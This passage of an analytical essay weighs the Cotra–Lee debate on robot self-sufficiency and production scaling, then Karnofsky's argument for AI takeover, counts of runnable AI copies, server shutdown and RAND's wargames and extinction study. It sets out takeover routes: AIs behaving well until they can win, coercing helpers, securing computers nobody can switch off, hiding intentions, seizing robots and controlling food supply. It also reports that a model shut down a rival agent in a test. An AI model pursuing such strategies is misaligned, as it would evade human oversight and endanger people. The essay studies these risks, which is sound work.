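Lee's favourite example is a delivery robot from the company Starship, a box on wheels that carries lunches at about 6 kilometres an hour. He saw it at George Mason University six years before the debate and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but delivery robots are still not everywhere. Lee does not know exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were small.

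Lee expects humanoids to have the same trouble on a larger scale. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once someone has a prototype that can do everything a person can, he thinks it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

His other example is Waymo. He says its software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a Semafor report that Waymo now plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, a fivefold increase in 14 months. If Waymo succeeds, its history will support both Lee's point that getting a machine to work can take a long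 time and Cotra's point that it can spread quickly once it works.

There is little public evidence on how long humanoid robots last, and most of it comes from their makers. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 operating hours in six months, with few hardware failures. The forearm, where the company had to pack a lot of machinery into a small, hot space, failed most often. A robot working day and night would reach 1,250 hours in 52 days.

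Makers of fixed industrial arms claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, though Sickler (2019) doubts such claims in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*. The two figures measure different things, but nobody has yet shown that a humanoid can work for nearly that long.

How long a robot has to last depends on its purpose. According to Binder, a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. So 1,250 hours would be just enough, if the robot were as good as the worker and needed no repairs. Interruptions also cost factories money. A factory that is 99 per cent reliable loses about five hours a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, those five hours would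 cost $3 million.

An AI population trying to survive would have no customers to lose, so it could tolerate robots that break down too often for a factory to keep, as long as repairs took little robot labour. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. If the robot worked day and night, *k* would be only about 0.05 if making and fitting a new motor took 8 hours of robot labour, but about 1.2 if it took 200 hours, and the population would then shrink.

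Poor durability could still delay self-sufficiency, because companies will not build millions of robots that lose them money. This is a good reason to expect self-sufficiency later than Cotra does, but not to conclude that machines will always need us.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that so much of the workers' knowledge is tacit, meaning they have never written it down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop one particular machine from going wrong.

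Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this knowledge before any catastrophe, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that AI might become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be profitable, because he thinks the factories have probably automated most routine work already, and saving salaries might not make them produce chips much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. If new factories are short of skilled workers, as Collier suggested, she thinks automating those workers' jobs would make a lot of money.

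In 2014 Lee made a similar argument about language, writing that a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with books about Chinese would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers. Language models have since become fluent in Chinese mainly by training on text, so his example was a poor guide to what machines can learn from reading. But the models had an enormous amount of Chinese text to learn from, whereas the right setting for a machine in Taiwan may not be written down anywhere.

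Toyota is trying to transfer such knowledge from its master craftsmen to a robot called ELEY by having its workers train it, Blake (2026) reports in *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028*. After about 1,500 rounds of practice over two weeks, ELEY could fold T-shirts almost perfectly. This shows that the method works for a simple skill, but chip-making involves thousands of specialised ones.

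If people vanished, the AIs would also have to learn to make chips before the existing ones wore out. If those chips and their spares lasted 15 years, AIs that needed 20 years to learn would not survive. Cotra's first answer is therefore safer for the machines than her second, because the training would take place while people were still there to correct mistakes.

### Specialised machines and their helpers

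Lee says a humanoid robot makes no sense for most jobs because a simpler robot can do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply. A person might put a box of parts beside the robot, for example, so that it doesn't have to walk. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job this way, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. The economy could then become highly automated and still stop without people.

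Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate the last few per cent of the work. She compares this to software, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Later, broad training produced models that learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Collier asked about the thousands of minor parts involved in making chips, since nobody has much incentive to automate each one. Cotra answered that a general-purpose robot would not need a separate development programme for every job.

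Toyota's plans fit Lee's view for now. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that the company estimates it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but that most would be conventional industrial machines. The experience of Agibot, a humanoid maker, is some evidence for Cotra's view. Its first workstation in one factory took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). But Cotra's forecast requires giving robots new jobs, which is much harder than copying a workstation.

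### Machines more like living things

Lee's strongest reason for thinking machines might never become self-sufficient is that living bodies may have advantages that steel and plastic cannot match. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Engineers also don't know how to make anything that heals the way a cut finger does.

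Cotra responds that AIs might skip ordinary robots. Highly intelligent systems could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Cotra's January post, these machines resemble bacteria and reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They would provide the self-copying unit that Lee found missing in 2014, without requiring quartz mines or parts such as elbow motors.

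Bacteria prove that self-replicating machines are physically possible, but not that AIs could design one to do the work of a chip factory. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. Progress on robots can be tracked through sales and breakdowns, while this route might leave very little evidence until it worked. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are therefore less certain than the argument about robots alone would suggest.

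### From thousands of robots to a billion

Cotra asked whether, if robot production started doubling every year, people should extrapolate that growth as they do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but he did not think this applied to making robots easy to repair.

If companies make *P* robots in the first year and multiply output by *g* each year, the total after *n* years is

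*P*(*gⁿ* − 1)/(*g* − 1)

The table uses two starting figures, Cotra's rough figure of 10,000 robots a year and a higher one of 50,000. Counterpoint Research expects humanoid shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026.

| First year's output | Yearly growth | Time to make 100 million | Time to make 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles | About 13 years | About 17 years |
| 10,000 | Triples | About 9 years | About 11 years |
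| 50,000 | Doubles | About 11 years | About 14 years |
| 50,000 | Triples | About 7½ years | About 9½ years |

If output doubles every year, with 2026 as the first year, 100 million humanoids would be produced by the end of 2036, close to Cotra's ten-year date. Starting with five times as many robots would bring that date forward by only two or three years, so the growth rate matters more than the current number. Recent growth has been even faster than tripling, with almost four times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

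These totals include robots that have already worn out. If each robot lasted only a year and output kept doubling every year, about half of all the robots ever made would still be working, so reaching a given number of working robots would take about one extra year. Short lifespans matter much more once growth ends. Keeping 100 million robots in service would then take 100 million new ones a year if each lasted one year, but only 10 million if each lasted ten.

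Weak demand is the most likely reason growth would stall, since most humanoids still do little productive work. IT之家 reports that most of the growth from July to September came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids were useful. Theme parks and shops need only a limited number of robots. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean growth of about 80 per cent a year from 50,000 in 2026.

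**Parts** could also run short. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared the world's output of each component with the number a robot needs. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid in the report's calculation needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any.

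Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line in October 2026 and wants to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice as many as today's supply of those gearboxes would allow. Tesla also faces limits on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets and has to get about 10,000 parts and production components working. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) reports that Musk's earlier target was 10,000 robots in 2025, but that in January 2026 he spoke of several hundred.

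Factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They also looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War effort and then almost tripled each year. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

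Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand soared. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Even the lowest figure is about three times IDC's forecast, mainly because the robots in this scenario are much more useful. The estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots, which could speed it up later.

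The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects much faster progress, suggesting in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could convert the world's car factories and create a robot economy within months. But Ford took eight to ten months just to convert one plant from petrol to electric cars. Better planning might shorten that, though workers would still have to install the new machinery and wait for parts. Kokotajlo's timetable therefore looks too fast for the first robots, even if production sped up later.

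Hostile AIs would also have trouble building a robot army in secret. In a reply to a reader of Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need permits for its factories, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and employees would work out what they were making and report it. If it built on a deserted island, it would first need to build a port. Lee's objection to a secret army is convincing, but it doesn't apply if AIs take control of robots that companies have built openly for profit, and Cotra expects companies to build them.

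### How many people the machines still need

Machines might come to need far fewer people long before they could manage without any. Cotra therefore suggests a weaker milestone, the point at which a given number of people could keep an AI population going. In her example, a thousand people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work as AI directs them, and millions of robots do everything else.

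Lee agrees that such a society could exist a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. But he thinks it would need far more than thousands of people, and suggests tens of millions. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and those jobs are spread around the world. If the AIs need a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

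Arithmetic supports him. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. A thousand people could therefore staff fewer than 250 sites, and a modern economy has far more mines, power stations and factories than that. AIs could cover more sites by forcing people to work longer or moving them between sites, but probably not enough to run anything like today's economy. A much smaller AI population with simpler supply chains might manage.

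Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. The AIs would struggle to coerce so many people in so many countries, and enough of those people could stop the machines by refusing to work. If the AIs needed only a few thousand people, they might be able to recruit or coerce them all, and the rest of humanity would lose that power. The waiting strategy could therefore fail well before AI was self-sufficient.

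People could try to keep the number high. Lee has argued for keeping AI out of control of weapons and other key infrastructure. One of his readers went further and proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity. Binder thinks a complete halt would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that banned them. A rule covering only power grids and chip factories would cost less than a general ban, so governments might agree to it more easily.

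### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee would both track the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands. Lee would focus particularly on cost and repairs. Cotra would also like someone to map every step in producing AI and record which steps still need people.

| Indicator | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped each year | About 16,000 in 2025, with more than 50,000 expected in 2026 (Counterpoint Research) |
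| Quality of hands | No agreed measure, and Tesla's hands are still unfinished |
| Price | About $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 (Binder); $20,000 to $30,000 planned for Optimus (International Business Times) |
| Durability and repair | No industry-wide figure; more than 1,250 hours in six months at BMW (Figure) |
| Ability to handle new tasks | Limited; Musk says Optimus needs much more work (ETV Bharat) |
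| Humanoids compared with specialised robots | About 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms made in 2025 (Denain and Rivière) |
| People needed to sustain today's AIs | Tens of millions, which is Cotra's guess (Cotra and Lee) |

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is now rising rapidly, but he meant robots that could replace more and more of the workforce, and most of the new ones entertain visitors or help researchers. A better test would be whether factories that try humanoids in 2027 order more of them, and whether the robots can repair one another.

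## Control without pursuit: Holden Karnofsky's argument and RAND's study of extinction

Robots that could maintain themselves for decades would threaten people in hiding mainly if the robots went looking for them. But an AI system might gain control over people without looking for anyone. The last premise of the walk-away argument, that people are safe once they are out of the robots' reach, would then be false. Holden Karnofsky described how this could happen in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Cold Takes.

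Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks whether they could succeed and leaves aside why they would try, the question Kevin Warwick neglected. Other writers had imagined an AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky agrees that such a system could win, but argues that AIs about as capable as people would be enough if there were very many of them.

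His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company trains an AI that can do almost any job a person can do from a computer.
2. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so the same computers can then run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money and make the software more efficient, which allows the company to run more of them.
4. Because the copies are useful, companies and governments employ them throughout the economy, perhaps to operate robots and weapons as well.
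5. If the copies are hostile, they mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning. They persuade, pay or threaten some people into helping them, and so obtain computers that nobody else can switch off.
6. They build up more resources than the rest of humanity has, and take over.

In Karnofsky's account, people do most of the work of making the AIs powerful because it is profitable. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks AIs without bodies would be just as worrying.

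### Where the hundreds of millions come from

Karnofsky's number comes from a single division. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for

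10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

That is the same as running roughly 300 million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1 and equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Both assumptions are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, though he says that using all of her central estimates would increase the number of copies. His training figure is for an AI built around 2036. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure.

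| Calculations to train | Calculations a second to run | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

If a human-level AI came from a much smaller training run than Karnofsky assumed, the first AI population might be the size of a town. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach 10³⁰ calculations around 2030.

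Companies also own many computers that they don't use for training, so it makes sense to count what those can run. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. However, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day of human programming, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

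Karnofsky's number is therefore at the top of Epoch's range. Epoch also counted only work that AI models could already do, and those models could not fully replace 7 million employees. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about two and a half years.

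Other forecasts are in between. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of 30 million copies of GPT-6 and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure of perhaps 100 million human equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The forecasts rely on similar reasoning about computing power, so their rough agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

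Seven million skilled workers are fewer than the population of Switzerland, and a country of that size could not normally defeat the rest of the world. With so few copies, Karnofsky's AIs would need to be much faster or more capable than people, or to keep their plans secret for a long time. They could rely more on numbers if there were 300 million copies and growing.

### The objection that AI has no body

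Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that software can affect the world through computer networks, organisations and the people who act on its output, as well as through robot bodies. They are answering the objection that software cannot take over a physical world. They cite experiments in which language models learned to use other software to complete tasks, but add that these experiments do not show that a model could reliably run a power grid.

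Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines 50 million of them. He considers their lack of bodies the best counterargument to the idea that AI could take over, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new robots. He also doubts they would need to be physically present, because people already do a great deal for people they have never met. For example, a company can hire a contractor entirely by email.

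The first of Amodei's routes depends on how many machines there are and who can update their software. RAND, an American research organisation, has warned that a software update might one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI. The hacked vacuum cleaners showed that one flaw can expose thousands of machines, though few of today's robots would be much use to an attacker.

A sceptic can still argue that an AI's influence has to pass through people or machines, and that either can block it. A clerk can refuse a payment, and an engineer can require a physical key before a valve opens. Such checks are worth keeping, but companies have an incentive to remove them because waiting for approval is slow. Someone who approves hundreds of an AI's decisions a day may also stop examining them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a fairly limited system that controls something important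 can have more effect than a brilliant one with no permissions.

Today's AI systems could not carry out Karnofsky's scenario, although the abilities they would need do not require a body. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), these systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

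### Switching off the servers

People could switch off a hostile AI population's computers. Karnofsky concedes that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects the AIs to find a way around it. They might obtain computers through human allies, or pretend to work for a company while using its servers for their own purposes.

How easily people could disconnect the AI copies depends partly on how many there are. At the computing power Karnofsky assumes per copy, 300 million copies would need 3 × 10²² calculations a second. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵, so the copies would need at least 30 million of them. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 and can draw 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The copies would therefore fill more than 40 such sites, which people could easily find and disconnect. Newer chips and better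 software would reduce that number, but probably not enough to hide the whole population. A thousand copies would need only about 100 chips and could run almost anywhere.

A takeover that began in secret would therefore have to start small and avoid attention as it grew. But Karnofsky mostly expects companies themselves to run the large population of AIs, which would then have to hide only their intentions.

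Sienicki and Sienicki consider an off switch useful when people notice the danger in time, know which computers are involved and can stop them without causing worse harm. The last condition will probably be harder to meet as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI. An organisation might have the legal right to switch a system off but hesitate because it could not keep working without it.

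RAND explored this problem in exercises with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in each of which 10 to 16 participants played senior US officials advising the president during a massive cyberattack. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents spreading through the world's networks without human control. Many participants thought that current US capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

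The exercises suggest that officials would lose time working out who was responsible for such an attack. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. The exercises are not evidence that such an attack is likely or even possible, because their designers decided in advance that the agents had spread.

RAND has also studied more drastic ways to stop an AI that had spread worldwide, including shutting down the internet, using other AI systems against that AI, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, one of Munroe's hopes. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND found none of the three reliable, and all risked doing enormous damage to people.

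### Whether the AIs would cooperate

If many companies and governments have powerful AIs, some of those systems might protect people from others. Karnofsky argues that this balance of power would not help if the AIs had more in common with one another than with people and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans.

This reply assumes that the AIs would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky openly asks readers to suppose that they coordinate, so his argument cannot show that they would. Even identical copies might not cooperate. Two copies of Omohundro's chess robot would compete for the same computers, each to win its own games, and Claude Mythos 5 has already shut down a rival agent in a test.

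AIs may also cooperate more than people do. Copies of one model are likely to reason in similar ways, so each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if the systems share a weakness, they may cause large-scale harm without cooperating.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he thinks people might not act on them in time. He compares the AIs to a country's citizens before a revolution, who avoid hopeless attacks on the government and then rise up quickly when they see a chance. The comparison is reasonable, though governments have put down many revolts because informers reported them early. AIs watching other AIs might warn people in the same way, if they were not part of the plot.

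### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Even if Karnofsky is right that AIs could defeat humanity, it does not follow that they could kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate case, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to stop the AI would fail and why no group anywhere would survive and adapt.

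The walk-away argument is most convincing here. It requires only that some people are too far away or too well hidden for the machines to reach, not that anyone can outrun a robot. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tested this idea. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

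The team considered three dangers: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering. It asked whether an AI could use them to kill every human, and left aside whether one would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions:

- **Nuclear war:** the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction.
- **Pathogens:** it could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out.
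- **Geoengineering:** it judged this a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, though it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the three scenarios. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. It would also have to keep operating without human maintainers, because it would still have to reach the survivors after society had collapsed. Cotra and Lee disagree about this last ability. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

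Vermeer puts the minimum population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand people. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000. They might still struggle to recover if they were spread evenly, because a city of a million would have 100 survivors and most villages would have none. A few intact communities on remote islands might do better than a larger number of isolated people.

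Dispersal works because an attacker has to succeed everywhere. Suppose 1,000 remote communities each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. But if one cause affects them all, such as a change in the planet's climate, 1,000 communities may be no safer than one. This is probably why geoengineering troubled RAND's team more than nuclear war did.

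The study has two important limits. First, it looked at only three dangers, and an advanced AI might find others. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such risks, made this point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), writing that RAND had in effect tried to predict what something much smarter than its researchers would do. Second, as RAND acknowledged, an attacker could combine several methods, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

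The Observatory's main criticism is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of about 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including cause extinction.

The example leaves out the German invasion, which had already killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers, and the German troops and Dutch officials on whom the occupation relied. Even so, including the soldiers raises the share only to about 0.04 per cent. One reader objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the standard, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction rather than conquest. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means RAND's results do not contradict Karnofsky's argument.

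### Where people would go

Escaping for a few days is easier than living elsewhere for years. Twenty kilograms of dry rice contains about 72,000 kilocalories, enough to feed a person on the move for about four weeks. After that, people who have walked away must find food, grow it or get it from someone else.

Before farming, everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. In their *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones put the world's population in 10,000 BC at about 4 million. The historical estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million. By 1800, farmers using mainly human and animal muscle supported about a billion people. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make with large amounts of energy, was feeding 48 per cent of humanity.

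| Source of food | People it could support | Share of today's 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering, as in 10,000 BC | 1 to 10 million | 0.01 to 0.12 per cent |
| Farming without engines or synthetic fertiliser, as in 1800 | About 1 billion | 12 per cent |
| Modern farming without synthetic nitrogen fertiliser | About 4.3 billion, using the 2008 share | 52 per cent |

If McEvedy and Jones are right, there are now about 2,000 people for every person alive just before farming began. A million refugees living off the land at that pre-farming density would need a quarter of the world's ice-free land, an area roughly the size of Africa.

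These are rough guides to what would happen after a disaster. Survivors would have better seeds, tools and knowledge than people did in 1800. But most of today's city dwellers have never grown a crop, farmers no longer keep enough draught animals, and there is less wild game than there was 12,000 years ago. A sudden change would also kill many people before they could adapt. So a few million people could probably live far from cities and power lines, but billions could not.

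Most people depend on several systems at once. Farms need fuel and fertiliser, lorries need roads and working payment systems, and all of these need electricity and communications. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a failure in one system can spread to others and make repairs harder, although backup systems and alternative suppliers can stop the spread. They add that a society can keep the equipment and expertise it needs but lose the ability to organise them.

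An AI in control of these systems would not have to chase anyone, because people would have to come to it for food. It could reward people who obeyed and withhold food from the rest. People would have some leverage, but only while the AI needed their labour.

People who fled Kherson could go to parts of Ukraine that still had shops, hospitals and a government, but after a worldwide takeover, people might no longer run these things anywhere.

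### Surviving and keeping control

"Getting away" can mean that some people survive, that most people survive, or that humanity keeps control of its future. The case for walking away is good if the goal is for some people to survive. A few thousand people would be enough, and RAND's work suggests that even a determined and very capable AI would have trouble reaching them all.

For most people to survive, farms, power grids and transport would have to keep working, so too many people leaving their jobs could cause a famine. Leaving might also make it harder to keep control, because an engineer who knows how to disconnect a data centre is much more useful near it than far away. Refugees might live undisturbed for generations, but only while whoever controlled the rest of the world allowed it.

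People could also lose control without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right, alongside extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which people could never recover. They express the total probability of these outcomes as

*P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Here *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* is any of the three permanent outcomes, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. They give no numbers. Suppose, as an illustration, that *P*(*C*) is 10 per cent, *Q* is 95 per cent, and the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 2 per cent. The total chance of permanent loss is then 2.5 per cent. If better refuges raised *Q* to 99 per cent, the total would fall only to 2.1 per cent, because refuges don't prevent a gradual loss of control. Refuges might help even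 less than this, since people who survived in them could still lose control for good.

A gradual loss of control would come from handing more and more decisions to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating is not disempowerment in itself, because people stay in control if they can change the rules, replace the system or take the work back. The danger is that they keep the legal right to do these things but lose the skills and organisations they would need. It would also be hard to know when the loss had become permanent, since failing to regain control for 20 years does not prove that nobody ever could.

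Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous chemicals and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would help people survive a catastrophe whether or not AI caused it. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the risk is highly uncertain. The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible.

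Participants in RAND's exercises wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. These would help feed and supply people during an attack. They would also make an off switch more usable, because a hospital that cannot work for a month without its AI system may keep it running even after its managers have stopped trusting it.
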